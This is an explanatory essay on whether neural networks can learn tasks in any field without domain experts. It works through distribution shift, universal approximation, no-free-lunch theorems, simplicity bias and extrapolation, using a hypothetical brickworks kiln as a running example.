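# Can neural networks learn any task without a domain expert? The claim and the evidence on generalisation

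## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by comparing the network's outputs with known right answers and adjusting them to reduce the difference, many thousands of times. The same small family of training techniques produces networks that transcribe speech, translate between languages, forecast the weather and write software.

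Some engineers and researchers conclude from that breadth that a network can learn tasks in any field from examples, without field-specific engineering or a domain expert. A domain expert is a person with specialist knowledge of the field, such as a radiologist or a meteorologist. Under this general-purpose claim, the network is an "anything box" that turns examples into a working system. Whether the claim holds affects whom a hospital or a factory has to hire and how far it can trust the systems it buys. Much of the disagreement arises because the same words cover several propositions, some well established and others doubtful.

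### How a network learns from examples

A hypothetical brickworks wants to predict the hourly output of its kiln. Its log holds two years of hourly records, each with a temperature, a fuel reading and the tonnes of sound brick produced. An engineer sets up a small network with two input units, eight hidden units and one output unit. Each connection between units multiplies the value passing along it by a number called a weight. Each hidden unit adds up the values it receives, adds a number called an offset, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output unit does the same but keeps negative totals. Counting weights and offsets, this network has 33 adjustable numbers, whereas large language models have billions.

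The weights start out random, and the first forecasts are accordingly useless. Suppose the network gives 8.0 tonnes for an hour that in fact yielded 9.5. The error is 1.5 tonnes, and the training program squares it, to 2.25, so that large misses count for more. Over all *n* records, the quantity to reduce is the average squared error:

E(w) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)²

xᵢ stands for the two readings in record *i*, yᵢ for the output that the factory measured, w for all the weights together, and f(xᵢ, w) for the network's forecast. Backpropagation calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower E. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E (w ← w − η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step). After enough steps, the forecasts are usually close to the measured outputs. The general-purpose claim starts from the fact that nothing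 in this procedure is specific to kilns. An engineer could replace the readings with pixels and the tonnes with diagnoses, and the arithmetic would hardly change.

A close fit to the log has little value in itself, because the factory already has those answers. The goal is generalisation, which means giving correct answers on inputs that were not in the training data. Engineers estimate this by training the network on part of the records and testing it on the rest.

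How well a network generalises depends partly on its architecture, the layout of its parts, which engineers fix before training. The psychologist Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes the best-known example, convolution, which most image networks use. Convolution constrains the connections so that the network treats an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. Because the designers build this in, the network does not have to learn it from examples.

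Convolution is one source of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern over another when both fit the training data equally well. Suppose the kiln log has records only at 900, 950 and 1,000 °C. A straight line and a wavy curve may pass equally close to all of them but give different values at 975 °C, where the log has no record. Someone who knows that the true relation is a straight line plus noise can rule out the complicated curves, as the blog Caches to Caches points out, but for data with many inputs the underlying structure is often unknown.

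Engineers can also start from a network that has undergone pretraining, which means training on a large, broad body of data before adapting the network to a particular task. The brickworks might begin with a network that a kiln manufacturer had trained on the logs of a thousand other kilns, then adjust it with a few weeks of its own records. A general model, such as a large language model, is a single pretrained model that its maker offers for many tasks. A specialist model is designed or trained for one field or task.

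### When the data in use differ from the data in training

Testing on held-back records implicitly assumes that future hours will resemble past ones, meaning that they have the same distribution. A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. Data from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution, and data from any other are out-of-distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model trained on and that of the data it receives in use. Shifts take three forms, and the remedy depends on the form.

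Sometimes the inputs differ from those in the training data, which statisticians call covariate shift. The brickworks' log covers 900 to 1,050 °C, but a manager runs the kiln at 1,200 °C. The behaviour of clay has not changed, but the log has no records at that temperature. If output rose with temperature throughout the log, the network may well predict high output for an hour in which the bricks slump and none are usable. Records from the new range would fix the problem, but the factory would have to ruin some bricks to collect them.

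The proportions of different kinds of case can also change while each kind stays familiar. Statisticians call this label shift or prior shift. Suppose a reading of 960 °C with moderate fuel is equally likely in an hour of steady running, when the kiln yields 10 tonnes an hour, and in an hour of start-up, when it yields 4. If start-ups make up a tenth of the log, the best single forecast for that reading is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 tonnes. The factory then moves to shorter runs, and start-ups make up half of all hours. The best forecast is now 7.0 tonnes, but the network still gives 9.4. An engineer who knows the new proportions can correct for them without new measurements.

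Concept shift, a change in the link between input and answer, does more damage. If the brickworks buys a different clay, or its temperature sensor starts to read 20 degrees low, the same readings go with a different output. The old records are then misleading, so having more of them doesn't help. The factory needs new records, and somebody has to notice that the clay or the sensor has changed.

A network can also do well on held-back records by learning an unreliable pattern. Suppose the kiln's operators turn down the fuel whenever they see a batch cracking. Low fuel then predicts low output throughout the log, including the part held back for testing. If a manager concludes that more fuel will rescue a cracking batch and turns it up, the pattern will break, because fuel will be high but output will still be low. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in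 the training data but fails elsewhere because it has no lasting link to that answer.

### Four versions of the claim

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate the propositions that the "anything box" label runs together.

1. The representation version: a network can represent any relation between inputs and outputs. For the brickworks, this means that some setting of the weights, in a large enough network, reproduces the kiln's true behaviour. Only a mathematical proof that some relation lies beyond networks of every size would count against it, and for a very broad class of relations the universal approximation theorems prove the opposite. Marcus, a critic of the wider claim, accepts this version in principle. As he adds, whether a network can learn the relation in practice depends on many other factors.

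2. The one-method version: the same training method works in every field, given examples from that field. Contrary evidence would be a field with plentiful, accurate examples in which the standard method keeps losing to methods with specialist knowledge built in. A field in which every method fails is a different matter. There the inputs may simply not contain the answer, which is bad news for anyone who wants a prediction but does not single out neural networks.

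3. The one-model version: a single trained model works in fields to which nobody has adapted it. A language model would forecast the kiln's output from a written description and a few readings. Poor results on tasks absent from its training data would count against this, especially where a specialist model does well. Good results on tasks that were in its training data would count for little.

4. The no-expert version: no stage of the work needs a domain expert, from framing the problem to checking the result. No kiln engineer would choose which readings to log, or decide whether to believe a forecast for 1,200 °C. The evidence against it would consist of projects in which a team without such a person predicted the wrong quantity, trained on faulty labels, or approved a system that then failed in use, where a specialist would have caught the mistake.

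Evidence for one version of the claim is not evidence for the others. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the reinforcement-learning researcher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats an example from Toby Ord. Google DeepMind's MuZero could learn many games, but its engineers had to train a separate network for each. MuZero is therefore evidence that one method can learn many games, but not that one model can. Likewise, a method that succeeds in fifty fields may have needed a specialist in each to prepare the data.

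### The case for general methods

Researchers have argued over general methods and hand-coded knowledge since the 1960s, and the more successful approach has changed several times. Early programs relied on general search procedures. Sutton recalls in the Patel interview that people called these methods "weak" because they used no knowledge of a field, and called programs that encoded human knowledge "strong". The strong approach produced the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. Speech recognition was already moving towards statistical methods. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a competition in the 1970s, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*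 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2022) says that neural networks had most of their core techniques by 1986 but lacked the data and computing power to perform well, and that other statistical methods took the lead. Neural networks returned to prominence in 2012 with record results on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The field has since been called deep learning, after the many layers in its networks.

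Sutton concludes from this history that when researchers build their own understanding of a field into a program, it helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough, he argues, eventually comes from scaling up search and learning as computing power gets cheaper. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go two decades later.

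Read as a forecast about decades of research, Sutton's essay strongly supports the one-method version. It is less useful to a brickworks that must choose a system this year, because Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term" and that modern vision networks still have convolution and certain invariances built in. His best examples also come from board games, where the rules define success and nobody has to frame the problem.

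Karpathy (2017) made a related argument from an engineering perspective in *Software 2.0*. Programmers write the instructions for ordinary software, whereas the source code of "Software 2.0" consists of a dataset and an architecture, which training compiles into a network. Karpathy argued that this approach suits a large share of practical problems because people can collect examples of the right behaviour much more easily than write rules for it. When a network fails on a rare case, engineers add labelled examples of that case instead of writing new code.

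Karpathy expected the approach to spread wherever repeated evaluation is possible and takes few resources. He also warned that networks can fail silently, for instance by adopting biases from datasets too large for anyone to examine properly. His later remarks put more weight on the need for easy evaluation. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach, 2026) reports a talk that uses the ease of checking results to predict what automation will reach next. On this account, models can excel at code and mathematics and still give foolish advice about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash.

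Academic statements of the one-method version also carry a condition. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) called supervised learning (learning from examples with known answers) "effectively solved" for cognitive tasks, provided that there is enough high-quality labelled data. That is a strong assumption in fields where only a specialist can supply the labels. The one-model version appeared in *One Big Net For Everything* (Schmidhuber, 2018), which proposed a single network that would keep learning new tasks without forgetting its earlier skills. Large language models have since made the idea of one model for many fields familiar, though they gain their range by pretraining on text.

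Language models may not bear out Sutton's lesson, because they depend on huge quantities of human writing as well as on computing power. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The soft reading is that methods that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to methods that rely on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Rogers argues that language models fit even the soft reading badly. A chess program can generate as many games as its designers like, but text has to come from people, and its quality depends on their reasons for writing it. Even text generated by another model depends on human writing, because that model learned from it.

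Sutton partly agrees. He told Patel that language models use massive computation but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If Rogers is right, expertise has moved from the program into the data. The one-method version of the claim would survive that change quite well, but the no-expert version would not, at least for fields whose knowledge exists mainly in what specialists have written.

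### Rules of thumb and their limits

Most defences of the general-purpose claim do not specify when a network should work, but *When to Assume Neural Networks Can Solve a Problem* (2020), a post from the software company MindsDB, sets out four rules in descending order of confidence.

| A network can probably solve the problem if... | Confidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| another machine-learning method has already solved it | Almost certain | Playing chess decently |
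| someone has solved a similar problem, and the differences do not seem significant | Very high | Product recommendations for a parrot shop, after success at a snake shop |
| a person can solve it with little outside context, and its inputs and outputs are no larger than in problems already solved | High | Predicting a printing machine's yield from temperature and humidity |
| the inputs are enough to determine the answer, and are small enough | Reasonable | Predicting the shape of a protein |

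The post presents these as habits that have worked in practice and claims no scientific evidence for them. The rule about printing machines applies almost exactly to the kiln. An engineer would run the machine under different conditions, record the yield and fit an equation, and a network can do the fitting as well or better. But the post acknowledges that unless somebody tests the machine at 4,000 °C, the data won't show that it melts at that temperature and yields nothing. An engineer might suspect this without a test. In the terms above, this is a shift to new inputs, and the knowledge needed to anticipate it comes from outside the log.

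Two of the other rules also rely on expertise, but less obviously. Applying the rule about similar problems requires judging which differences matter. A programmer can probably do this for a pet shop. The post extends the same reasoning from breast cancer to cancers of other soft tissues, though it acknowledges that this case is less certain because data is lacking. Whether those cancers are similar enough is largely a medical judgement.

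Protein folding raises a different difficulty, because the network was easier to train than to evaluate. MindsDB's author trained a fairly simple network for half a day and got results better than chance, but could not be sure how accurate they were because the official measure was hard for non-specialists to find, understand or implement.

### What the critics dispute

Marcus agrees that networks do well when data are plentiful and the test cases closely resemble the training cases, but he disputes that they do well when the test cases differ more. In a 1997 experiment, he trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The numbers were in binary, and the training set contained only even numbers. The networks gave correct answers for the even numbers in the training set and for some other even numbers, but failed on all the odd ones. For example, they returned 14 when given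 15.

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the training data fit both the rule "copy the input" and the rule "copy the input, but end with 0". The networks' inductive bias led them to the second, wrong rule, and adding hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus saw the same weakness in larger systems. When Jia and Liang inserted distracting sentences into reading-comprehension passages, the mean accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus concluded that deep learning was one tool among many and not a "universal solvent".

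Parts of this critique are out of date. Marcus wrote in 2018 that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning to answer questions such as whether a polyester shirt would make a salad. Language models now answer such questions routinely, and Patel pointed out in 2025 that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* (2024), Marcus acknowledged "immense progress" but held that his argument had been about the obstacles to general intelligence.

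His central point has also become harder to test. In 1997 he knew every example in the training set, but Sutton observes that researchers can now only guess what a language model was trained on, so a right answer may reflect generalisation or earlier exposure. Sutton also argues that gradient descent finds weights that solve the training problems, but where several solutions exist, nothing in it favours the one that generalises well. He says researchers adjust their systems until they get one that does. If Sutton is right, the people who tuned a general method deserve part of the credit for it.

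Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the one-method and no-expert versions of the claim. They describe a "central dogma" of deep learning, which holds that a new problem requires only new training examples because generic architectures and training algorithms are sufficient for the rest. They think this belief obscures the difference between perception, judgement and social prediction. Recognising an object in a photograph is an example of perception, while social prediction includes predicting who will commit a crime or perform well in a job. Accuracy in social prediction is low, and deep learning has trouble beating simple regression, a much older way of fitting a formula to data. These results are strong evidence against the idea that examples are enough in every field, but weaker evidence against neural networks in particular, since the simpler methods also do poorly.

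The two authors concede that deep learning is general by the standards of earlier machine learning, that its researchers have proved sceptics wrong before, and that in many fields expertise has turned out to matter less than people once thought. Their suggestion that Sutton's lesson holds only for "highly circumscribed" tasks looks weaker now that language models can do such varied work.

Their argument about framing does not depend on how capable the models are. They cite a study of car financing in which a team of data scientists struggled even to define the target variable, the quantity the system should predict. The brickworks has a small version of the same problem. "Output" could mean the tonnes that leave the kiln, the tonnes without cracks, or the tonnes that customers keep. Training can reduce the error E on any of these, but a low E does not show which one the factory needs.

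Others would keep the domain expert and do without the machine-learning specialist. Thomas (2016), in *It used to be called big data and now it's called deep learning*, written for the teaching organisation fast.ai, argued that a company does far better to teach deep learning to one of its own domain experts than to bring in a deep learning expert. Thomas reported that a class of 100 students, who needed only a year of programming experience to enrol, were building world-class image-recognition models by the fourth week. This is a teacher's account of her own course, but it fits the one-method version of the claim, because students would be unlikely to learn the method so quickly if every field required a new one. It does not support the no-expert version, because Thomas still relies on a domain expert. She prefers to train that person because new deep learning graduates rarely have the experience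 that a business values, and tend to pursue interesting engineering problems over commercially important ones.

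## What mathematics says about learning without assumptions

Several mathematical results about what a learner can work out from examples alone confirm the representation version of the general-purpose claim. They also show that a learner can generalise only if it starts with some assumption about the data, although that assumption need not come from a domain expert. Most of the disagreement is about where the assumption comes from and whether it still holds for inputs outside the range of the training data.

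### Universal approximation

In 1989 Cybenko, Funahashi, and Hornik and colleagues published versions of the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Some network g with a single hidden layer, if it has enough units, then satisfies

|g(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K

Later proofs extend this to hidden units like those in the kiln network, which engineers call rectified linear units, or ReLUs. To see how such units approximate a curve, suppose that f(x) is x² on the range from 0 to 2, and write r(z) for a unit that returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network

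g(x) = 0.5·r(x) + r(x − 0.5) + r(x − 1) + r(x − 1.5)

has four hidden units. Its graph is a chain of straight lines that meets the true curve at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and it is never wrong by more than 0.0625. Eight units with joints twice as close cut the largest error to about 0.016, and further units can make it as small as anyone likes.

The theorem covers only inputs inside K, here the range from 0 to 2, so it does not constrain g(10). It also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and gradient descent may not find them. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, met this problem when they trained networks to label positions in a repeating sequence. Networks that received each position in a form matched to the length of the cycle made almost no errors on later positions. Other networks could in principle have learned that form but did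 not reliably do so in training, and their error rates stayed above 5%.

Wilson (2025) points out in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that kernel methods, an older family that combines fixed building-block functions, can also be universal approximators. The representation version of the claim is true, but it therefore gives little reason to choose a neural network over other flexible methods.

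### No free lunch

Wolpert's no free lunch theorems, from the 1990s, describe how learning methods perform on inputs outside the training data. In the best-known version, for yes/no questions, every method has an error rate of exactly one half on those inputs when averaged with equal weight over all possible ways of assigning answers to inputs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use an example small enough to check by hand. A learner has to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from its temperature (hot or cold), colour (bright or dull) and smell (reeking or not). These features give eight kinds of bowl. Suppose the learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty. There are four possible combinations of true answers for the other two. The table counts how many of the two answers a learner gets right if it expects the run of bad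 oatmeal to continue, and how many if it expects the last kind to be tasty.

| True answers for the two unseen kinds | Predicts "not tasty, not tasty" | Predicts "not tasty, tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| not tasty, not tasty | 2 right | 1 right |
| not tasty, tasty | 1 right | 2 right |
| tasty, not tasty | 1 right | 0 right |
| tasty, tasty | 0 right | 1 right |
| Average | 1 right | 1 right |

The other two possible pairs of predictions also average one right out of two. This average is the same however the six known bowls are labelled, so it holds across all 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds.

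Scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation, keeping the one that does best on held-back data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that does worst. Over all possible problems, each policy beats the other equally often.

The obvious objection is that nobody faces an even mixture of all possible problems. If every labelling is equally likely, the unseen answers are random and the six known bowls carry no information about them, so it is unsurprising that all methods do equally well. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, described this as a "uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

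Wolpert replies that he never endorsed the even mixture and uses it only as a tool for comparing methods. His more general result is that a method's performance depends on how well it matches the problems that arise. Showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not show that their distribution suits any particular method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert still needs to justify weighing problems evenly. Without assuming even weighting, they keep the weaker conclusion that any method using data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well.

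They also observe that many standard methods take a second input besides data, a model or set of candidate patterns that somebody chooses for the application. Learning theory can then justify the method relative to that choice. For the brickworks, somebody might assume that output varies smoothly with temperature. A kiln engineer could supply that assumption, but so could a programmer who has seen smooth curves in other factories. The theorems therefore rule out a learner with no assumptions, but they leave open whether one set of assumptions could serve nearly every field that people care about.

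### The reply from simplicity

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that one assumption works in most fields, which is that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, whereas a million coin tosses almost certainly do not. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. An average that counts all possible labellings equally is therefore almost entirely an average over labellings without a pattern.

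The labels in real datasets have patterns, which makes them compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several data tables and two photograph collections, and most of the compressed versions were far shorter than a plain list of the labels. They then looked for a similar bias towards simplicity in the networks. In one test, they took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. The networks predicted the labels well, even though their built-in assumptions about images were no help because neighbouring pixels had no special relation.

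Another test used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + i) × i. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions gave simple sequences higher probability than its smaller ones. Even copies of the earlier GPT-2 with random weights produced simple repeating strings far more often than chance would. Part of the leaning towards simplicity therefore exists before training, in the architecture and the way engineers set the starting weights.

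A leaning towards simplicity can produce a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone gives each candidate pattern h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1. Wilson gives the following bound, which for error rates holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training examples. If shorter descriptions get higher weights, a network that compresses to a small file has a small penalty, however many parameters it has. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 8 percentage points for a network that compresses to 1,000 bits and about 26 for one that needs 10,000. Lotfi and colleagues, whose work Wilson cites, used this approach to show that a network with millions of parameters would misclassify at most 16.6% of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of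 small photographs.

Wilson contrasts this approach with the older habit of consulting domain experts and building their constraints into each model. He prefers a flexible model with a soft bias, which favours some patterns without ruling out the rest. Finzi and colleagues, for instance, built networks with a soft bias towards treating rotated inputs alike. On molecules, whose properties do not change with rotation, these networks did about as well as networks with the symmetry fixed. Where the symmetry was only approximate or absent, they did much better. Somebody still had to propose rotation as the symmetry to favour, but a wrong proposal would have done less harm than it would in a network with the symmetry fixed.

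The reply from simplicity is strong evidence for the one-method version of the claim, but it has limits. It rests on observation, because no theorem shows that the world is simple. Wolpert raises this objection to earlier attempts to refute his theorems with complexity theory, which he says merely assume a convenient distribution of problems. The tests also used datasets that people had already collected and labelled, with columns that somebody thought worth recording. And two patterns can be almost equally simple. In Marcus's experiment with even numbers, both rules that fit the training data were short, and the networks learned the wrong one.

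The guarantees also hold only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that an engineer could choose the best of 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples, and the chosen model's error on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. That is a good argument for automating the choice of model, but if the factory buys a different clay, the 20,000 examples no longer represent the problem. Goldblum and colleagues explicitly treat failures on out-of-distribution inputs as a separate matter.

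### A bound on error after a shift

For shifted data the best-known result is a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes/no classification and compares a source distribution S, which supplied the training data, with a target distribution T, where the model will work:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of model h on the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target inputs differ, relative to the type of model in use. Any two such models give different outputs on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, which is the model with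 the smallest such sum.

Suppose the brickworks trains a model to predict whether an hour's bricks will crack and wants to use it at a second plant. If the model's error is 4% at the first plant, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 3%, the model's error at the second plant is at most 17%. The actual error may be much lower.

The factory can estimate the first term from its own log. It can estimate the divergence from samples of readings at both plants, as *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) notes, and the readings need no labels. But λ includes an error rate at the second plant, so nobody can measure λ without knowing which bricks cracked there.

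Suppose the readings at the two plants have exactly the same distribution, so the divergence is zero. If the clay is the same too, λ might still be 3%, and the ceiling is 4% + 0% + 3% = 7%. But if the second plant uses a different clay, the right answer might be reversed for readings that make up 30% of its hours. Any model gives the same answer to the same reading at both plants, so for those readings it must be wrong at one plant or the other. This makes λ at least 30% and the ceiling at least 34%. The unlabelled readings are identical in both cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to inspect fired bricks.

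Engineers sometimes try to reduce the divergence by training a network to represent source and target inputs in the same way, but this can raise λ. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment in which the best joint error was much higher on features from such a network than on features from an ordinary pretrained one. The network had made the two sets of inputs look alike partly by discarding information that the classifier needed.

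The bound can also be too loose to help. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine cat and dog photographs whose top-left pixel is always red in the training set and always yellow in the test set. One model recognises cats and dogs, and another does the same but swaps its answers whenever that pixel is yellow. The two models agree on every training photograph and disagree on every test photograph. Half the divergence is therefore 100% and the bound guarantees nothing, even though hardly anyone would expect a real classifier to fail because of one pixel.

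### What networks do beyond their data

The x² network from earlier has its last joint at 1.5. Beyond that point every hidden unit is active, so the output follows a straight line with a slope of 3.5 and reaches 32 at x = 10. With more and closer joints, the final slope approaches 4, which is the slope of x² at x = 2. In the limit the network continues along the tangent:

g(10) = 4 + 4 × (10 − 2) = 36

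The true value is 100. For any x above 2, the shortfall is (x − 2)², which is 1 at x = 3 but 64 at x = 10.

Someone chose those weights by hand, and gradient descent might have found others. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that as an input moves away from the origin in any direction, a trained ReLU network's output approaches a straight line. The difference between the slope and its final value shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the distance travelled. The proof assumes a single, infinitely wide hidden layer and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly straight very soon after the inputs left the training range, so the networks failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

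This limit applies to one common type of unit, and other types have their own limits. When Xu and colleagues used units that square their input, a shallow network continued a quadratic function well but a deeper one did not. ReLU networks can continue a linear function correctly if the training data vary in every direction. If one input never changes during training, or takes only positive values, the network may get the continuation wrong. Xu and colleagues connect this with misleading correlations, which leave some combinations of features out of the data. For example, a photo collection may show camels only in deserts.

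Xu and colleagues' remedy is to build the non-linear part of a task into the network. To find the shortest route to a town on a road map, for example, a program takes each neighbouring town, adds the length of the shortest route to that neighbour to the length of the connecting road, and then picks the smallest total. If designers build in the step of picking the smallest, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear, and it can then handle maps larger than any in its training data. They say that finding the right non-linearity requires either knowledge of the domain or an extensive search through possible designs. A search may therefore replace the expert if the team can test the candidate designs outside the range of the training data.

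### Is every new input an extrapolation?

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) dispute the common explanation that such failures happen because networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. They use a common geometric definition, under which a network interpolates when a new input lies within the convex hull of the training inputs. With one measurement per input, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

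When each example has many measurements, almost no new example falls inside the region enclosed by the training examples. A random point in a 100-dimensional cube has only about a 3 in 100,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of avoiding the outermost 5% at both ends of every dimension, so most of the space is near an edge. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, enclosing a typical new point takes about 2^(d/2)/d training examples, or about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

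Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs and in the values that a trained network computes from them. They picked values at random from the 512 inner values of a pretrained image network. With 10 values, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and about 1% or less for two sets of photographs. Since image networks classify such test images very well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that falling outside the hull does not in itself predict failure.

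In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but thinks it describes the wrong space. A network's inner values may all depend on a few underlying quantities, just as the position of every point on a clock's hands depends on the time. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress those values into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the original network's accuracy on digits and small photographs, and in that smaller space most test images fell inside the hull. More accurate networks needed fewer numbers. Closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

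The second account fits the successes of image networks better, because it explains why they can handle a photograph whose exact pixels are new. Wilson gives a similar explanation using photographs of faces. Two faces turned to the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network can learn to represent them as similar, which can help it estimate angles far from those in its training set. Both hull studies, however, tested networks on images from the same collections as the training data. The brickworks can't learn from either study what will happen at 1,200 °C, which is outside the range of its log on any definition.

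### Sample efficiency and learned priors

A more sweeping argument links extrapolation to sample efficiency, the number of examples a learner needs. People can look at a short stretch of a wave or a spiral and continue it, whereas a standard network fits the stretch but continues it incorrectly. On this view, the same weakness explains why networks need so much data. More examples only widen the range within which a network interpolates, so networks will not be able to solve problems that require true extrapolation until somebody invents a better algorithm.

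The usual reply is that pretraining gives a network good priors, which are expectations about what patterns are likely before it sees a task's data. People can continue a wave partly because they have seen waves before, and a network that has seen many kinds of data may gain the same advantage. Systems that generate their own examples, as game-playing programs do, can go further without new outside data. If pretraining covers enough fields, the wider range it provides may also be all a user needs.

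A test by Aguilar and colleagues supports the reply but also shows its weakness. They trained a small network on one cycle of a sine wave and asked it to continue the wave for another. Its average error on the new cycle was 156% of the wave's average size. TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series, was given the same first cycle and, with no further training, had an error of 9%. The researchers then replaced the wave with a polynomial that nearly matches it over the first cycle but diverges sharply afterwards. TimesFM continued the wave again, and its error against the polynomial was almost 100%, because the assumption it had gained from pretraining was now wrong.

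The universal approximation theorem applies to a function that somebody has already specified, whereas extrapolation means choosing among many functions that all fit the data. The theorem therefore does not support some defenders' argument that a network able to approximate any function can also approximate the operation of extrapolating. Pretraining is a better argument because it explains how a network might learn to choose sensibly. Pretrained models can now solve competition mathematics, so the prediction that more data and computing power could never overcome the problem looks much too strong. A weaker version of the prediction still holds for a factory whose process resembles nothing in the pretraining data.

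### Structural assumptions that make extrapolation possible

Two papers from 2026 try to specify what a learner must assume to extrapolate correctly. Aguilar and colleagues start from the fact that different processes can look alike within a limited range. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and differ only slightly in between. But at x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144.

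The authors prove a limit on how well anyone can tell such processes apart using noisy data from the shared range. If two candidates differ by ε on average (more exactly, in root mean square), the measurement noise has standard deviation σ and there are n records, then no test can be right with probability above

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

for both candidates. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point. Suppose that two formulas for the kiln differ by 0.01 tonnes within the logged range and that output varies randomly by about 1 tonne. With two years of hourly records, n is 17,520, and the limit is about 75%. A thousand times as many records would remove the difficulty, but so would a few records from a range where the formulas clearly diverge.

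Otherwise the modeller has to settle the matter by choosing how to represent inputs and outputs and what type of model to fit. Aguilar and colleagues compared such choices on several tasks, each time testing outside the training range or on data from a new source.

| Task | Network with raw inputs | Inputs in a suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sine wave | 156% error | 0.3% error (network) |
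| Predicting reaction rates in a simulated chemical system | 24% error | 0.0% error (linear fit) |
| Predicting the orbital periods of planets farther from their stars | 79% error | 3.8% error (linear fit) |
| Detecting tumours in slides from a new hospital | 0.754 | 0.984 (network) |

For the tumour scores, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the planet task, the suitable form came from Kepler's third law, which becomes a straight line when every quantity is replaced by its logarithm. A flexible network given the logarithms still had an error of 61%, because nothing in it favoured a straight line.

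These tasks favoured expertise, since scientists already knew the right form for most of them. For the tumour slides, the researchers first corrected for differences in dye using a physical model of how stained tissue absorbs light. But standardising the colours within each image, which requires no knowledge of dyes, worked just as well and scored 0.987. The right assumption was essential, but it did not have to come from a pathologist or physicist.

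Aguilar and colleagues name three conditions for extrapolation: a representation that matches the process, a model that can express the remaining relationship, and enough data to determine that relationship. In their artificial test with repeating patterns, the third condition required roughly 4^d examples for d inputs, or about 65,000 for eight. Using the correct representation for only some of four interacting inputs led to higher errors outside the training range than using the raw inputs. In another test, a representation with the wrong frequency had a lower error than the correct one inside the training range, but about thirty times the correct one's error outside it.

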